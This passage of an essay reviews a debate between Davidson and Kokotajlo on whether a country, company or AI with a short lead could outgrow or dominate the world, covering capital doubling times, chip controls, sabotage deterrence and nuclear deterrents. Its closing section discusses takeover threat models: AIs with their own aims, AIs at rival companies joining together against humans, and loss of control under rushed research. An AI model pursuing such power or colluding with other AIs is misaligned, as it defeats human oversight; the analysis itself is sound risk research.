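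Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded freely with one another, they would be the larger economy and would outgrow it. A country or alliance therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks AI could raise the American share above that level. Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The analogy is loose because Britain's rise took four centuries. But by Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half of world output.

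He finds one objection fairly convincing, which is that followers can copy technology the leader worked hard to invent. The leader's own companies would help them. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a lot by telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. If several AI companies competed for that business, the Germans might keep most of the profit, and the robots would be in Germany.

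To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales. Davidson concluded that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, and he was unsure whether any country would. He thought the most likely case was an alliance led by the United States that extended today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in the United States might also try.

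Members of such an alliance would have a reason to hesitate. If 51 of 100 equal parties can band together and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts this risk would stop them, because a shared ideology such as democracy could hold the alliance together.

Even a 90% share of world output might not last. Once the leader's technology neared its limits, others would catch up, unless the leader had used its advantage to take something scarce. Davidson's example is solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches Earth. A country that claimed most of the solar system while it was ahead could keep its advantage after everyone had the same technology. This scenario is very speculative, but taking land, minerals or chip factories could have the same effect on a smaller scale.

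### Kokotajlo's small country

Kokotajlo thinks imitation would be too slow to matter, and that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world. Using Israel as his example, he conceded that a six-month lead would probably not make up for having far fewer chips than the United States. He then supposed that Israel already had superintelligence and the United States was still six months from building it.

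Israel would first sell software, drugs, video games and consulting to the rest of the world and spend the income on minerals and other materials. It would also convert existing factories to make cheap, capable robots, which would help build better factories. By the time the United States was converting its first factories, Israel would be mass-producing advanced robots and weapons. Kokotajlo accepted that others would eventually catch up unless Israel conquered territory or expanded into space.

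The revised example assumes away Israel's shortage of chips instead of showing how Israel would overcome it. It also requires that nobody attack Israel or cut off its trade, as Kokotajlo acknowledged.

Davidson also argued that the leader would need help from companies that already know how to make complicated things. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. It could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the follower. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligent AI could hack ASML, buy it, bribe its staff or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because such companies keep secrets on offline machines and in people's heads. He added that going to the suppliers would take many months, because ASML's factories contain years of those suppliers' output.

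Davidson's argument is stronger if the lead is six months, because ASML only has to hold out until the follower also builds superintelligence. If the leader could stop everyone else from building it for years, ASML would have nobody else to wait for. Davidson considered this Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

### How fast can factories multiply?

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how fast machines could build more machines. Davidson estimated that the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as factories, equipment and infrastructure. A company starting with $1 trillion would have to double its capital every month to overtake everyone else in nine months.

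The next table extends that calculation to other starting points. It shows how quickly the leader's capital would have to double to match everyone else's before the lead ended, assuming no one else's grew.

| Leader's starting position | Doublings needed | With a 6-month lead | With a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion, against $400 trillion | 8.6 | Every 3 weeks | Every 2.8 months |
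| 5% of the world's capital | 4.2 | Every 6 weeks | Every 5.6 months |
| 25% of the world's capital | 1.6 | Every 3.8 months | Every 15 months |

These requirements may be too strict, because Kokotajlo counts only capital that is useful for further growth, and many existing buildings and roads would do little to help build robots. Even if only a tenth of the $400 trillion counted, though, the company in the top row would still have to double its capital about every five weeks.

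Most estimates are much slower than that. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government figures on what each industry buys from the others to calculate that physical output in a fully automated economy would double roughly once a year. Damon Binder, interviewed for Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, reached about the same figure even with heavy regulation. The two estimates are not independent, since both use the same kind of data. *The industrial explosion* also gives a doubling time of about one year for robot factories that use today's physical technology. It predicts an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers and raises physical output tenfold within a few years.

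If output doubled every year, a leader six months ahead on the same path would have only 1.4 times the follower's output. Robot production is currently growing more slowly than that. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts its average doubling time at about three years, and it cannot grow much faster until new factories open. A shortage of precision gears limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. Although that is about 30 times current output, Epoch AI's figures make a takeover of world industry within months look very unlikely with anything like today's supply chains.

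Superintelligent AI might find much faster ways to build things. Kokotajlo's example was self-replicating nanotechnology. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, covers the case for output that doubles every week. If output could grow that fast, a six-month lead could be decisive. But such growth would require physical technology that nobody has yet shown to work, as well as better AI.

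Davidson and MacAskill also discussed whether an authoritarian country could develop advanced AI later than its rivals but build an industrial economy around it sooner. China, for example, already has the world's largest manufacturing sector. If software progress levels off before most of the new factories exist, the country that builds fastest could overtake the one that first had the best AI.

### What rivals could do

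Other countries would have strong reasons to intervene before a leader became unbeatable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes "mutual assured AI malfunction", modeled on nuclear deterrence, as the basis for stability. A country that tried to gain total dominance through AI could expect its rivals to disable the project. They might begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centers.

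Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this threat already exists, because nobody can currently defend above-ground data centers against hypersonic missiles. Building them deep underground would take three to five times as long and cost far more. A rival might also act whether or not the leader could control its AI, since a superintelligence would threaten the rival's survival either way.

Sabotage could erase a six-month lead by delaying the leader's project six months, without destroying it. The leader could also use sabotage, doubling a six-month lead by delaying its follower six months. Kokotajlo expects a company or country with the only superintelligence to think of this quickly.

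Deterrence depends on rivals agreeing on when a project has gone too far and noticing in time. Both would be hard if the leader kept its best models secret and its advantage grew gradually. Better AI could also strengthen the leader's defenses. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. For now, security at AI companies does not seem that strong, judging by how quickly a start-up's agents got into Anthropic's business systems.

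A trade embargo would be less dangerous than an attack and could do serious damage to a small country that imports its chips and raw materials. But every country that joined would lose business with the leader, so each would be tempted to leave the embargo to the others. An embargo would do less damage to an alliance that had most of the world's industry.

Nuclear weapons are the other obstacle. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country. The gap with North Korea is ten times the one Sytsma used to mark extreme economic superiority. Davidson agreed he had overlooked this, but thought a country with such a large economic lead would probably find a way to remove its enemies' ability to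 retaliate.

Overcoming a rival's nuclear deterrent might mean finding hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or shooting down nearly every incoming missile. Hendrycks and colleagues say AI might make all of these possible. The leader would have to be almost certain of success, because a few surviving warheads could destroy its largest cities. It would also have to build and deploy the necessary equipment before its lead ended.

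### When a company or an AI is ahead

A company could restrict sales of its technology more easily than a country could, because it alone decides what to sell and to whom, whereas a country would have to stop hundreds of businesses from exporting. But a company has no army, competes with other companies at home, and has to obey a government that would become alarmed long before the company controlled half of the world's industry.

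Davidson considered it plausible but unlikely that a company could outgrow the world. In a later comment, he suggested a more realistic case in which a company six months ahead spends about $250 billion on physical capital that doubles every month. That is about three times what Anthropic raised in its stock market listing. If the doubling time stayed the same, the company would have about $16 trillion of capital after six months, or 4% of what everyone else has. Davidson expected the doublings to get faster but still thought the company probably wouldn't outgrow the world.

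According to Kokotajlo, Christiano agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress accelerates. But he did not think the same of smaller groups such as companies.

Kokotajlo replied that a company that could take control of its government would not have to fight it. The company could use AI for lobbying and political campaigns, or persuade the government to combine all American AI chips in one project to beat China and then put the company's leaders in charge. Political influence therefore looks like a more realistic route to dominance for a company than industrial growth, though other companies would lobby against it.

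An AI with its own aims might also hold the advantage. When Kokotajlo imagines a company taking over a government, he usually assumes the company has already lost control to the AIs it built. Such an AI would still need factories, robots or people willing to help it, so the physical limits would still apply. But competition between developers might offer much less protection. In 2021, Kokotajlo thought the most plausible disaster was one in which powerful AI systems joined together against humans. If AIs at rival companies did so, a follower that caught up would strengthen the coalition instead of checking its power.

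A short lead could make a developer more likely to lose control of its AI. A developer that expected to lose its advantage in six months would be tempted to let AI run the research at full speed with little human checking. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would very probably lead to a loss of control.
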